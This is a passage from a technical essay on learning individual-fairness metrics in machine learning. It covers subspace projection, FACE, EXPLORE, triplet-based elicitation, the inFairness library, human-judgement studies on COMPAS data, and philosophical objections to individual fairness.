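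Regularisation prevents this. If the fit penalises the sum of the squared lengths of the weight vectors, the penalty is smallest when c makes the vectors add up to zero, and their span then has at most k − 1 dimensions. An analyst can also prevent the problem by using only the differences a_1 − a_k, a_2 − a_k and so on, which do not depend on c. Yurochkin and colleagues' formula takes the span of the raw weights and includes no penalty, so anyone who implements it has to add one of these fixes. Weights that add up to zero are linearly dependent, so A^T A is not invertible until the analyst drops one of the columns of A.

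Using finer categories also removes more directions from the data. Projecting out five racial groups can remove up to four directions, while two groups remove one, and each additional protected attribute adds its own. This loss is tolerable with 40 features, but with six it might leave almost nothing to compare people on.

### When the protected attribute is needed

An organisation that wants to ignore gender in this way has to know some people's gender first. Yurochkin and colleagues assume that it knows the protected attribute for a small subset of the training data. The organisation fits the group-membership predictor on that subset and computes P once. It can then train the decision model and use it on new applicants without asking for the attribute, because the x they supply already contains the proxies.

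This helps an organisation that is not allowed to collect the attribute from its customers, or to use it in a decision. A lender could fit the predictor on a survey of volunteers and keep the answers away from the people who build the credit model. But the volunteers would have to resemble the applicants. If the men who answer the survey work unusually short hours, the regression underestimates how well hours predict gender, and the metric then includes differences in hours that the projection should have removed.

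The Adult experiment does not take advantage of this. The income model receives gender and race as columns in its data, and the vectors e_g and e_r make the metric ignore them. If the data had no such columns, those two vectors would be unnecessary and only the predictor's weights would be projected out.

The benefit also depends on the quality of the predictor. Ceccon and colleagues found that gender in Adult is easy to predict from the other features, so a direction fitted to that task reflects a strong pattern. If the other features contain almost no information about the attribute, the fitted weights are mostly noise, and projecting them out removes an arbitrary direction without improving fairness. Even a good predictor gives only one direction for each pair of groups, and other directions may still carry group information.

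### FACE: comparable examples in place of group labels

Sometimes nobody has group labels, even for a subset of the data, but examples that should count as similar are easy to list, with personal names as the standard case. FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) finds the sensitive directions from such lists. Yurochkin and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix, and Mukherjee and colleagues name it and analyse its error in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. Their other method, EXPLORE, fits the metric to pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable.

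An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, an image or a person, usually computed so that items used in similar ways get similar lists. FACE assumes that the embedding φ of each example is a sum of three parts:

φ = Au + Bv + ε.

The vector u holds the sensitive attributes, v holds the attributes relevant to the task, and ε is noise. The matrices A and B map these attributes to directions in the embedding. Nobody observes u or v, but comparable examples have nearly the same v, so differences among their embeddings must come from Au or the noise.

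The method subtracts the group's average embedding from each member's embedding. This removes Bv, which the members share, and leaves only their differences. Singular value decomposition then finds orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the centred embeddings vary along them. The first K directions span the sensitive subspace. The metric uses S = I − QQ^T, where Q is the matrix with these K directions as its columns.

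Two small groups show why each needs its own centring. Suppose the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the groups are

- (1.4, 0.2), (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8);
- (4.4, −1.8), (5, −1) and (5.6, −0.2).

Subtracting each group's own average turns its points into (−0.6, −0.8), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the decomposition then recovers the sensitive direction exactly. If an analyst instead pooled all six points and subtracted one overall average, the gap between the two groups would largely determine the first direction, which would be about (0.84, −0.54), almost perpendicular to the sensitive direction. The metric would then omit the relevant difference between the groups and keep the sensitive differences within them.

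For their sentiment classifier, Yurochkin and colleagues used GloVe embeddings, which represent each word by 300 numbers. They took about 11,000 names from a public list of popular baby names in New York City, treated them as one group of comparable names, and removed the top 50 directions. They did not use the race or gender that any name suggests. Only 32 of these names were among the 94 they later used to test the classifier.

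They also tried a more direct version based on expert knowledge, using the embeddings of the 94 test names as the sensitive directions. The difference between any two of these names then lies in the sensitive subspace, so their distance is zero. This guarantee covers only the listed names, and the projection can remove as many as 94 of the 300 dimensions. The directions from the baby names don't guarantee zero distance for any pair, but they come from a much larger sample of names.

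### How many directions to remove

The analyst has to choose K. If K is too small, sensitive variation remains in the distance, and if it is too large, the projection removes variation that the task needs. At the extreme, K = 300 would make all words identical.

The number of directions used varies a lot. The documentation for *bias_direction* in AllenNLP, a language-processing toolkit, describes a similar method that represents a concept such as gender by a single direction, and notes that using more than one is uncommon. Yurochkin and colleagues used 50 because they wanted names to be interchangeable in every respect. Two names can suggest different genders, races, ages, religions or countries, and the embedding may record each of these in several directions.

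A natural way to choose how many directions to use is to stop where the variance explained by each successive direction falls sharply. If it declines gradually, there is no clear place to stop, and the choice depends on how much accuracy the analyst will give up. That requires a judgement about relevance, which the method was supposed to avoid.

### How far the estimated subspace can be wrong

Examples treated as comparable are never perfectly comparable. For instance, a list of baby names probably includes some that are also positive words, such as Grace or Joy, so part of the variation among the names would be real variation in sentiment. The decomposition cannot separate that part from the rest because it selects directions only by how much variance they have.

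Mukherjee and colleagues bound the resulting error, which they measure as the size of the difference between the estimated matrix S and the true one. For two subspaces with the same number of dimensions, this runs from 0, when they coincide, to 1, when the metric counts in full some direction that it should ignore. The bound has one term that shrinks as the number of examples grows and another, the bias term, that does not. The bias term is

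b = 1 / (r − 1),

where r is the smallest variance along any sensitive direction divided by the largest variance that comes from other sources.

If the sensitive variance is 11 times the other variance, b is 0.1. Two examples that differ only in sensitive ways should be at fair distance zero. If their ordinary distance is 5, an error of 0.1 can put them at most 0.5 apart. The bound b rises to 0.5 when the ratio is 3 and to 1 when it is 2. The error can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 is uninformative.

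The method can still work when the bound is uninformative. Suppose the sensitive direction is horizontal and the leftover relevant variation runs along the diagonal. If the ratio of sensitive to leftover variation is 11, the first direction tilts 2.6 degrees from the horizontal, an error of 0.05. If the ratio is 2, it tilts 13 degrees, an error of 0.23, and the metric still ignores most of what it should. The method fails outright when the leftover variation is larger than the sensitive variation and at right angles to it. It then removes the relevant direction and keeps the sensitive one, and more examples of the same kind only make it do so more precisely.

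The ratio uses the smallest sensitive variance, which limits how many directions anyone can remove with confidence. If three sensitive directions have variances of 11, 5 and 2, and the other variance is 1, the ratio is only 2 and the guarantee for the whole subspace is useless, despite the direction with variance 11. For a useful guarantee on a subspace of 50 directions, the variance of even the weakest must be well above any other variance among the names.

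FACE works best when people can assemble groups whose members are alike in every relevant way but very different in sensitive ones. Names in a sentiment task come close to this. Such groups are much harder to assemble for loan applicants, because somebody would first have to find applicants who are equally creditworthy but differ in race, gender and background, and deciding who belongs in such a group is most of the work of writing a metric.

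### The inFairness library

IBM put both constructions into inFairness, an open-source package for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The package also includes EXPLORE, tools for auditing and correcting existing models, and SenSR, which trains a model to perform well on inputs moved a small distance, as measured by the fair metric.

The library's version of the regression metric differs slightly from the published one. IBM's documentation, *inFairness.distances.logistic_sensitive_subspace module*, gives the softmax formula for several groups, but IBM's published code fits a separate two-group logistic regression for each protected attribute and stops with an error if an attribute has more than two values. A user with five racial groups has to turn them into yes-or-no columns first.

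The results on Adult would differ as well. By default, the code adds both a predictor and a unit vector for every protected attribute, so with gender and race as the protected attributes it would remove four directions, while Yurochkin and colleagues removed three. It also leaves out the race column when it predicts gender, and it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of the weight vector.

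The library's penalty tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which can matter when proxies overlap. Suppose two columns are near copies of each other and both predict gender. The original recipe's penalty spreads the weight evenly, so the sensitive direction is about (0.71, 0.71). The library's penalty tends to put all the weight on whichever column is slightly better, which gives (1, 0). Two people who differ by 1 in one column will also differ by about 1 in the other, so their difference is about (1, 1). The original recipe reduces the distance between them from about 1.41 to 0, but the library's version only reduces it to about 1. The second column still contributes to the distance as a proxy for gender, even though the regression may predict gender equally well in both cases.

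According to IBM's *Source code for inFairness.distances.sensitive_subspace_dist*, the FACE code subtracts averages only when the user passes a list of groups. If the user passes one group as a plain array, the code decomposes the uncentred data, and the first direction points largely towards the group's average. For the first of the two groups above, that direction would be about (0.87, 0.49) instead of (0.6, 0.8), and the metric would keep 40 per cent of each sensitive difference. Putting the single group inside a list avoids the problem. The user must also set the number of directions, which has no default.

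Development of inFairness seems to have stopped. piwheels' *inFairness*, a package listing, dates the first version to June 2022 and the latest, 0.2.3, to 10 April 2023. That last version added a way to retrieve the fitted regressions, so users can check how well each one predicts its attribute before relying on the direction it supplies. In 2026, DepScope's *inFairness*, a package-monitoring record, still listed version 0.2.3, with 584 downloads a week, a health score of 33 out of 100 and a recommendation to consider alternatives. Some of the code also remains in use through AIF360, IBM's broader fairness toolkit, which includes a SenSR wrapper around the inFairness module but requires users to supply the distance.

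## The case for learning the metric from human judgements of similarity

A projected metric gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, although nobody chose those weights. A loan officer might not be able to write down better weights, but may still be able to say which two of three applications are most alike.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) argue that people often cannot explain what they mean by fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. Their example comes from the 2018 US Open final, where the umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange. Another player, James Blake, tweeted that he had said worse and got no penalty. Blake could compare himself with Williams without a general theory of how umpires should behave.

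Ilvento takes the same view of similarity and suggests why learning from human judgements might work. An admissions officer cannot remember every grade, essay and reference in two applications and compare them line by line. She probably has a rough idea of what makes a good student, such as talent and a good work ethic, and compares applicants on that. Even if she cannot explain how she infers those qualities from an application, her judgements contain information about them that an algorithm can try to extract.

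### The fairness arbiter

Ilvento's method depends on a fairness arbiter, a person who understands the task, has no explicit biases or arbitrary preferences, and answers honestly. It assumes that the arbiter's answers follow a true metric D, with distances between 0 and 1. It also assumes that there is either one arbiter or several who agree on every decision, that the arbiter's opinions do not change during the questioning, and that no answer contradicts another.

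The arbiter answers two kinds of query. In a triplet query, the arbiter judges whether person a is closer to person b or to person c. In a real-valued query, the arbiter gives the distance between two people as a number. Most people have never had to produce a consistent set of such numbers, so Ilvento treats real-valued queries as very burdensome and replaces them with triplet queries wherever possible.

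The method also doesn't try to recover D exactly. The Lipschitz condition only limits how differently a model may treat two people, so underestimating their distance is safe. Suppose the true distance between two applicants is 0.5 and the learned distance is 0.4. A model that keeps their approval probabilities within 0.4 of each other also keeps them within 0.5. If the learned distance were 0.6, the model could satisfy the learned limit and still violate the true one. Ilvento calls a metric that never overestimates D, apart from a small allowed error, a submetric. Underestimates reduce accuracy because they force the model to treat people more alike than it has to. A submetric that put everybody at distance zero would be safe but useless, because the model would have to treat everyone the same.

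To build a submetric, Ilvento picks one person r as a representative and uses

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|.

Suppose the arbiter puts x at a distance of 0.7 from r, and y at 0.3. Then D_r(x, y) is 0.4. The true distance between x and y is at least 0.4, because by the triangle inequality the route from r to x through y cannot be shorter than 0.7. It could be as large as 1, in which case the submetric would underestimate it by 0.6.

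The loss is worse when two people are the same distance from r. If z is also 0.3 from r, the submetric puts y and z at distance zero, although they could be up to 0.6 apart. A second representative, s, can help. If s is 0.2 from y and 0.7 from z, then y and z must be at least 0.5 apart. Ilvento computes the estimate from every representative and keeps the largest, which still never overestimates the true distance.

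### How many questions the arbiter has to answer

For one representative r, the arbiter first sorts everyone by distance from r, using only triplets ("is r closer to this person or that one?"). Sorting N people takes on the order of N log N comparisons. The arbiter then gives numerical distances from r to the nearest and farthest people in the list. If the two distances differ by more than the allowed error α, the algorithm cuts the list in half and repeats this step on each half. Otherwise it assigns everyone in that part of the list the distance of its nearest member. According to Ilvento, the number of numerical distances the arbiter must give is on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger.

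With 10,000 applicants, log N is about 13 (in base 2), and N log N is about 133,000 triplets. With α at 0.05, 1/α is 20. These formulas leave out constants, but even a few hundred real-valued answers would be far fewer than the 10,000 needed to ask for each person's distance from r, or the 50 million needed for every pair.

The number of triplets grows quickly with more representatives. Ilvento gives the example of a population in which 31 per cent of people have at least 4 per cent of the population within a distance of 0.1. To cover those people with 95 per cent probability, the formula requires about 155 randomly chosen representatives, or roughly 20 million triplets for 10,000 applicants. Even then, the guarantee allows a distance that involves one of the covered people to shrink by up to 0.6. Ilvento describes these guarantees as conservative and expects better results from choosing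 representatives more cleverly, such as by skipping candidates close to an existing representative.

An organisation can also question the arbiter about a sample of people and use the answers to estimate distances for everyone else. For each representative, it trains ordinary classifiers to predict whether a new person is within 0.1 of that representative, within 0.2, and so on, then combines the predictions into a distance. This works only if such classifiers can learn the arbiter's boundaries from the available features, which Ilvento assumes.

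Real arbiters make mistakes, so Ilvento also analyses a version that tolerates some error. The arbiter may declare small differences "too close to call", and its numerical answers may be off by a bounded amount. The number of real-valued queries then no longer grows with N, but the errors add up. If each answer may be off by 0.05, the guarantee for new people allows overestimates of a little over 0.4 on a scale that runs to 1.

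This version still assumes that all the answers reflect one true metric. It allows for an arbiter who is slightly unsure how far apart two applicants are, but not for two arbiters who disagree about whether job tenure matters. Ilvento leaves such disagreement to other work on combining rankings.

### EXPLORE: fitting a metric to yes-or-no answers

EXPLORE, the second method in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, doesn't need consistent answers about which pairs are comparable. It treats each answer as partly random and assumes that a person calls a pair comparable with probability

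2σ(−d²), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and d is the Mahalanobis distance between the two. At d² = 0 the probability is 1, at d² = 1 it is 0.54, and at d² = 3 it is 0.09. Without the factor of 2, the probability for two identical people would be only a half.

The method then uses maximum likelihood to look for the matrix S that makes the observed answers most probable. The logarithm of this probability is a concave function of S, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. The algorithm adjusts S in small steps to increase this probability, and after each step it replaces S with the nearest matrix that gives no negative squared distances.

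An example with one feature shows how people's judgements determine the weights. Suppose every pair differs by one standard deviation of credit history and in nothing else. If people call 54 per cent of these pairs comparable, the fitted weight on credit history is 1. If they call only 9 per cent comparable, it is about 3. In general, if they call a share p of the pairs comparable, the weight is ln(2/p − 1).

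Under the same formula, disagreement can produce the same weight as uncertainty. Suppose half the panel thinks credit history is irrelevant and always answers "comparable", while the other half thinks it is decisive and never does. Then p is 0.5 and the weight is 1.1, the same as if every member were unsure. EXPLORE's creators recommend it over FACE when there is less consensus on who is comparable, and it handles occasional errors well. But when a panel is divided on principle, the method produces a compromise that every member might reject.

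### Labels in place of judges

The published experiments with EXPLORE didn't use human judges. For word embeddings, the researchers labelled 50,000 random pairs of baby names comparable and 50,000 pairs of positive and negative words incomparable. For the Adult income data they used a rule:

- two people of opposite gender in the same income group (both above $50,000 or both below) are comparable;
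- two people in different income groups are incomparable.

They fitted S to pairs labelled in this way, then projected out the gender predictor's direction by replacing S with (I − P)S(I − P), where P projects onto that direction. The remaining directions get their weights from data, unlike in the projected metric.

The rule is a crude substitute for a human judge. It labels a woman earning $51,000 and a man earning $500,000 comparable, but a woman earning $49,000 and a man earning $51,000 incomparable. Trained on many such labels, the metric puts weight on features that separate high earners from low earners, so two people end up close together if they look likely to earn similar amounts.

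The more serious objection is that past incomes may reflect discrimination. An employer might pay a man $55,000 and a woman with the same qualifications and duties $45,000. A fair-minded judge would call them comparable, but the rule labels them incomparable because of the pay gap. Fitting the metric to that label then raises the weight on other features that differ between them, such as a more senior job title that the employer gave only to the man. Projecting out one gender direction afterwards removes some of this effect, but not necessarily all. The procedure also doesn't project out any direction for race, so features that are correlated with both race and income keep their weight.

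Discrimination affects what people earn, so a metric fitted to earnings can reflect that discrimination. This matters less if the only aim is to predict earnings, but it matters a lot if a lender or employer uses the metric to decide who deserves equal treatment. Individual fairness is supposed to check what a model learns from past outcomes, and a metric fitted to those outcomes cannot provide an independent check.

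### Noisy triplets

Olson and colleagues return to triplets, which they expect experts to find easier than numbers. In one of their examples, a doctor judges which of two images a chest X-ray is more like in its evidence of pneumonia. Unlike Ilvento, they don't ask for any real-valued answers, and they allow the expert to make mistakes on triplets.

They assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952. When an expert has to say whether person i is closer to j or to k, the probability of answering "j" is

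1 / (1 + exp(−[d(i, k)² − d(i, j)²])).

If the squared distances to j and k are equal, the expert picks each person half the time. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, the expert picks the closer person 73 per cent of the time, and if they are 1 and 4, 95 per cent of the time.

The unknown metric is a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix K has low rank, so K can be written as AA^T, where A has one row for each feature and r columns. This resembles Ilvento's guess about admissions officers. With r = 2, the expert compares people on two hidden qualities, each a weighted sum of the features. The low rank also leaves fewer numbers to learn. With 20 features and r = 3, A has 60 entries, while a full symmetric matrix has 210 independent entries.

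The algorithm looks for the A that makes the answers most probable, by minimising the average over all answered triplets of

log(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the squared distance to the person the expert did not choose, minus the squared distance to the person the expert chose. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves A a small step in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, could go wrong here because the loss is not convex in A. Olson and colleagues prove that the loss behaves well close to the true answer, so they first compute a good starting point.

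That starting point comes from a spectral method, which uses eigenvectors. For each person i, the algorithm uses the triplets to build a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards those the expert judges farther from i. The share of time the walk spends on each person indicates how far that person is from i. The algorithm collects these estimates for everyone, removes an arbitrary constant, and solves an eigenvector problem to get a first version of A.

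The main theorem bounds the error in the estimated matrix after T steps of gradient descent with n people:

‖K̂ − K‖ ≤ C(e^(−T) + 1/n),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on T or n. The first term shrinks so fast that the number of people soon determines the accuracy.

However, the theorem assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all triplets, and the number of triplets grows with the cube of n. Halving the 1/n term therefore takes twice as many people and eight times as many answers. The theorem also treats the number of features p as fixed. Olson and colleagues say that their results for gradient descent still hold when p grows, as long as p⁴ (160,000 for 20 features) is small compared with n.

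### What the simulations tested

The experiments used far fewer people than that. For the synthetic data, Olson and colleagues generated 120 people with 20 features, drew a random matrix of rank 3 as the true metric, and simulated answers to half of all triplets. They did the same with real data on employment, credit card default, diabetes, house moves and crime, reduced to 20 features each. After 200 steps, gradient descent came close to the true matrix in every setting, so the method can work well even outside the range where its theoretical guarantees are strongest.

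They then used the learned metric to train a small neural network with SenSeI, a method for individually fair training from the inFairness library, and tested the network under both the learned and the true metric. One test is an audit that searches, for each person, for a point at a small fair distance where the network does much worse. The score is the average ratio of the new loss to the old one, and a fair model scores close to 1. A stricter test finds the largest ratio of the gap in outcomes to the fair distance over all pairs. This ratio is the smallest L for which the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

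| Data | Audit score, learned metric | Audit score, true metric | Largest ratio, learned metric | Largest ratio, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Crime in communities | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Synthetic, mildly correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |

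The audit scores under the learned and true metrics mostly differ by well under 1 per cent. The exception is the crime data, where loss increased by 11 per cent in the audit under the learned metric and by 18 per cent under the true metric. A score near 1 is easy to get, because a model that gave everyone the same outcome would score exactly 1 under any metric. The results don't include the networks' accuracy, so some networks may have been fair mainly because they had learned little.

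The largest ratios agree less well. In the last row, the treatment of some pair of people is almost twice as unequal, relative to their true distance, as the learned metric would show for any pair. Olson and colleagues point out that this measure is unstable because it depends on a single pair, and a tiny error in a tiny distance can change it a lot. That is a good reason to prefer the average when comparing methods. But the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair, and the average can be low even when one applicant is treated unfairly.

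These experiments generated all the answers from the Bradley-Terry model that the algorithm assumes, using one true metric. They therefore show that the algorithm can recover a shared metric from noisy answers, but they can't show that a panel of doctors or loan officers shares a metric. The amount of data is also unrealistic for human judges. Half of all triplets for 120 people is about 840,000 answers, which would take about 2,300 hours at ten seconds each, more than a year of full-time work.

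### Spreading a few judgements over many people

A panel that can judge only a small share of pairs needs a way to extend its answers. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for graphs, such as networks of co-authors or of products that people buy together. It repeatedly trains a model with a penalty for treating the two members of a known similar pair differently, then uses what the model has learned to predict further similar pairs and adds them to the list. It also adds some pairs at random, because the predictions would otherwise cover only people who already appear in a judged pair.

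On a co-author network, ordinary training gave an accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 and a bias score (how differently the model represents similar people) of about 32,600. A penalty on the known pairs alone reduced the bias to about 8,000 and the accuracy to 0.88. FairExpand reduced the bias further, to about 2,800, but accuracy fell to 0.78. It had the best combined score on five of six datasets, with accuracy weighted at 70 per cent.

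Salganik and colleagues also simulated their experts. They computed similarity values from the same features the model receives, then hid most of those values. Predicting the hidden values is much easier this way than it would be if a loan officer's judgement depended on something the features barely record.

### Do people agree enough?

Both Ilvento's guarantees and the theorem of Olson and colleagues require people's answers to reflect a single metric. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* assumes that in many areas people agree more than they disagree about what is fair. Two studies from 2019 can help test this assumption because they collected human judgements on the COMPAS reoffending data.

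Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Participants all saw the demographics and criminal history of the same 200 defendants. For each defendant, they rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale and said whether they would grant bail. The researchers kept the 20 participants who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes.

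Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from participants' ratings of defendants instead of asking about it directly, assuming that people's ratings reflect the fairness metric they hold. Two of their three learning methods treated defendants with the same rating as similar and all others as dissimilar. The third turned the ratings into triplets, so that a defendant rated 2 was closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. The resulting metric captures whether defendants seem equally dangerous, which is only one part of whether they deserve equal treatment. If participants rated Black defendants as riskier than white defendants with the same record, the metric would count those defendants as dissimilar. Participants also earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later record and lost ten cents for each that did not, which encouraged them to predict reoffending rather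 than judge fairness.

The researchers trained each metric on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, averaging over ten random splits. The learned metrics were much better than ordinary distance at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's, but only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the five nearest neighbours. In a separate test on the COMPAS tool's own risk scores, ordinary distance got 31 to 40 per cent of triplets wrong, depending on how far apart the scores had to be, and the learned metrics got 29 to 39 per cent. The improvement was never more than 5 percentage points, and the reported uncertainties are about 3 to 6 points, though Wang and colleagues call the margin large.

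They did not report how closely the 20 participants' ratings agreed, although all 20 rated the same people. They did find that participants differed widely in granting bail. Participants granted bail to an average of 19 per cent of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but the rate ranged from zero for some participants to 76.5 per cent for another. For defendants rated "likely" to reoffend, it ranged from zero to 95.6 per cent.

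The bail results are weaker evidence against a shared metric than they seem. Two judges can agree completely about which defendants are alike even if one is much more lenient, just as two lenders can obey the same metric and approve very different numbers of people. The results show that the participants disagreed about how much risk to accept, but not whether they disagreed about similarity.

Jung and colleagues showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants and asked whether the two people in each pair should get equal treatment. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the person had reoffended, and they got no guidance on what fairness meant. A student who thought police watch minorities more closely could therefore discount a Black defendant's record.

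Jung and colleagues trained a separate model for each student instead of trying to learn a metric. They trained each model to predict reoffending as accurately as possible while keeping its predictions close together within every pair that the student had marked as equal. The students marked 1,432 pairs in total, an average of 33 each.

Meeting the students' demands reduced accuracy much more for some students than for others. For some, a small increase in error removed most of the unfairness. For others, the model could do no better than mix its best predictions with random guesses. The number of pairs a student marked explained part of this difference, and its correlation with the error was about 0.69. But even among students who marked about 16 pairs, the error varied by nearly 8 percentage points, out of a full range of 18 points from the best model (0.32) to the worst constrained one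 (0.50).

Jung and colleagues interpret this as great variability in people's conceptions of fairness. Part of the variation may be luck, because the students judged different pairs, and two students with identical views could have ended up with demands that were not equally hard to meet. There are about 17 million possible pairs among the 5,829 defendants. If the researchers drew each student's 50 pairs separately, as their description suggests, the chance that even one pair came up for two different students was only about one in eight, so it was practically impossible to measure agreement directly.

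Luck cannot explain all the variation, though, and the students clearly differed in how readily they called two people equal. If every student had the same two-in-three tendency to mark a pair as equal, each would usually have marked between 27 and 40 pairs, and it would be extremely unlikely for several students to mark only about 16.

Even so, they may have shared a metric and differed only in how close two people must be to require equal treatment. One student might set that threshold at a distance of 0.5, and another at 0.2. Triplets avoid this problem, because the answer to "is a closer to b or to c?" doesn't depend on the threshold. But neither study asked its participants to compare triplets.

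The result was more encouraging when Jung and colleagues pooled the students' answers. A model that was free to violate any of the 1,432 demands could match the accuracy of an unconstrained model while violating about a quarter of them. Most of the demands were therefore compatible with accurate prediction, though the students may still have disagreed with each other's demands. The students had no personal stake in COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against basing any change to the tool on the students' answers.

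In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), groups of participants discussed fairness on the microlending platform Kiva. Every group could agree on three separate indicators of fairness but had trouble combining them into an overall assessment, because nobody could predict how a change in one would affect the others. One participant suggested starting with some weights and adjusting them by experiment. The groups' difficulty supports the premise that people can't write down a metric. It also raises a doubt about triplets, since choosing between an applicant with a similar income and one with a similar repayment record requires the same kind of trade-off.

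*Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, describes an interactive tool that elicits people's preferences among definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once. The tool deals with rules for a whole system rather than with pairs of people. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on which demographic features to ignore is closer to the problem of similarity, but it doesn't cover how to weigh the other features.

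### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether people share a metric, researchers would have to give many judges the same triplets, then give each judge some of them again a few weeks later. The repeats are necessary because the rate of agreement between judges is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose two judges have the same metric and answer as the Bradley-Terry model describes, on triplets where the squared distances are 1 and 2. Each picks the closer person 73 per cent of the time, so they give the same answer only 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Two judges with firm but different views could also agree on 61 per cent of triplets.

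Researchers could use the repeats to tell these cases apart. Judges who share a metric but answer noisily would match their own earlier answers only 61 per cent of the time, while judges with firm views would almost always match theirs. Researchers could then fit a metric to all the judges but one and use it to predict the remaining judge's answers. If it predicted them about as well as that judge's own earlier answers did, Ilvento's single arbiter would be a reasonable simplification. If the judges fell into camps, each with a metric that predicted its own members' answers well and other judges' answers badly, a single fitted metric would hide the disagreement.

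Such a study would be practical. At ten seconds per triplet, each judge could answer 200 in about half an hour, so 100 judges could provide 20,000 answers in around 55 hours of combined work. For a study of lending, the judges should include loan officers, people whom lenders have turned down, and regulators. A random half of the judges should see each applicant's race and gender, to test whether this information changes their answers. Close agreement among the judges would not prove them right, since they could share a prejudice.

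Researchers should also train a lending model on each camp's metric and count the applicants whose decisions change, to see how much any disagreement matters in practice. Two metrics can differ in many entries and still lead to nearly the same approvals, in which case the lender could use either. If decisions change for a large share of applicants, someone has to choose between the camps, and the triplets provide no basis for choosing.

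## The case that no metric can settle who is similar

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Fleisher (2021) raises four objections to the claims that individual fairness is the definition of fairness and that it deserves priority over other tests. Only one objection depends on how people obtain the metric, so the other three would remain even if a survey perfectly captured how people judge similarity. He accepts using individual fairness alongside other tests, because a clear violation is evidence of unfairness.

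### A model that treats everyone badly

Fleisher argues that a model can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. His first example is a college admissions system that rejects every applicant. It satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any metric, but applicants who would have done well at college can reasonably complain. In his second example, a tool that predicts reoffending satisfies individual fairness, and its makers then raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount. The gaps between people's scores stay the same, so the tool still satisfies individual fairness, but every defendant now looks more dangerous than the evidence supports.

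One reply is that such treatment is wrong without being unfair. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, define fairness as comparative, which implies that a college that rejects every applicant treats none of them unfairly. A rejected applicant who later does well at another university may have shown only that the first one made a mistake. The complaint of unfairness is stronger if the applicant can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

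Fleisher rejects this move because many accounts of fairness require that people's treatment be justifiable to them, and nobody could justify the blanket rejection to a good applicant. He adds that the narrower meaning would make individual fairness less useful to anyone trying to build ethical models. An example from Ben-David and colleagues supports him. Suppose 100 applicants are all similar, and a college accepts one and rejects 99. The smallest change that would make the decisions individually fair is to reject the accepted applicant too, which harms that person and helps nobody.

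Dwork and colleagues have a more practical defence. In their proposal, the decision-maker minimises its own losses subject to the metric, so a college that wants students would not reject every applicant. But an agency that fears blame for releasing the wrong defendant might well prefer inflated risk scores. The objection is therefore right that individual fairness is not a complete standard, but the condition can still be used to test how a model treats people relative to one another.

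### Judges who share a bias

Fleisher's second objection applies to metrics learned from human judgements. People have discriminatory biases, often without knowing it, and a metric fitted to their answers will reproduce any bias they share. Ilvento's method requires an arbiter without explicit biases, but that arbiter may still have implicit ones. Asking more people helps only with errors that differ from person to person.

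Suppose the right distance between a Black applicant and a white applicant is 0.10. Each judge's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.20, and all the judges share a bias that adds 0.15 when the applicants differ in race. The average of 100 judges will be about 0.25, give or take 0.02. With L = 1, a lender could then give the white applicant a chance of a loan that is 25 percentage points higher, when the right metric would allow only 10. With 10,000 judges, the random error in the average would shrink to about 0.002, but the average would still be about 0.25.

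Fleisher himself proposes checking group statistics as well, since a bias that is hard to see in any single pair may show up as a gap in approval rates. Such a gap is a reason to look for bias, but it could also come from real differences in ability to repay, and no one can tell which from the statistics alone. He also points out that moral philosophers face the same problem when they rely on intuitions about cases. They test their intuitions against principles and revise whichever seems less secure. A panel could do the same by reviewing its answers on pairs of applicants who differ only in race.

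Even unbiased judges would not be enough if someone with an interest in the result chose which pairs each judge compared. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) studies organisations that train a shared model on feedback from a community. Such an organisation can steer what the model learns by choosing who evaluates which items, even if every answer is truthful. An audit of a learned metric should therefore check who judged which pairs.

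The objection is a good reason not to rely on a learned metric alone, but it doesn't show that learning one is hopeless. It also applies to some degree to every method that uses human judgement.

### Moral judgements that come before the metric

The third objection goes deeper, because it would apply even to a panel with no biases:

1. A fair metric has to count some differences between people and ignore others.
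2. The idea of similarity doesn't determine which, because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others.
3. To choose, someone must already have judged which differences it is fair to act on.
4. Individual fairness therefore presupposes judgements about fairness and cannot define it.

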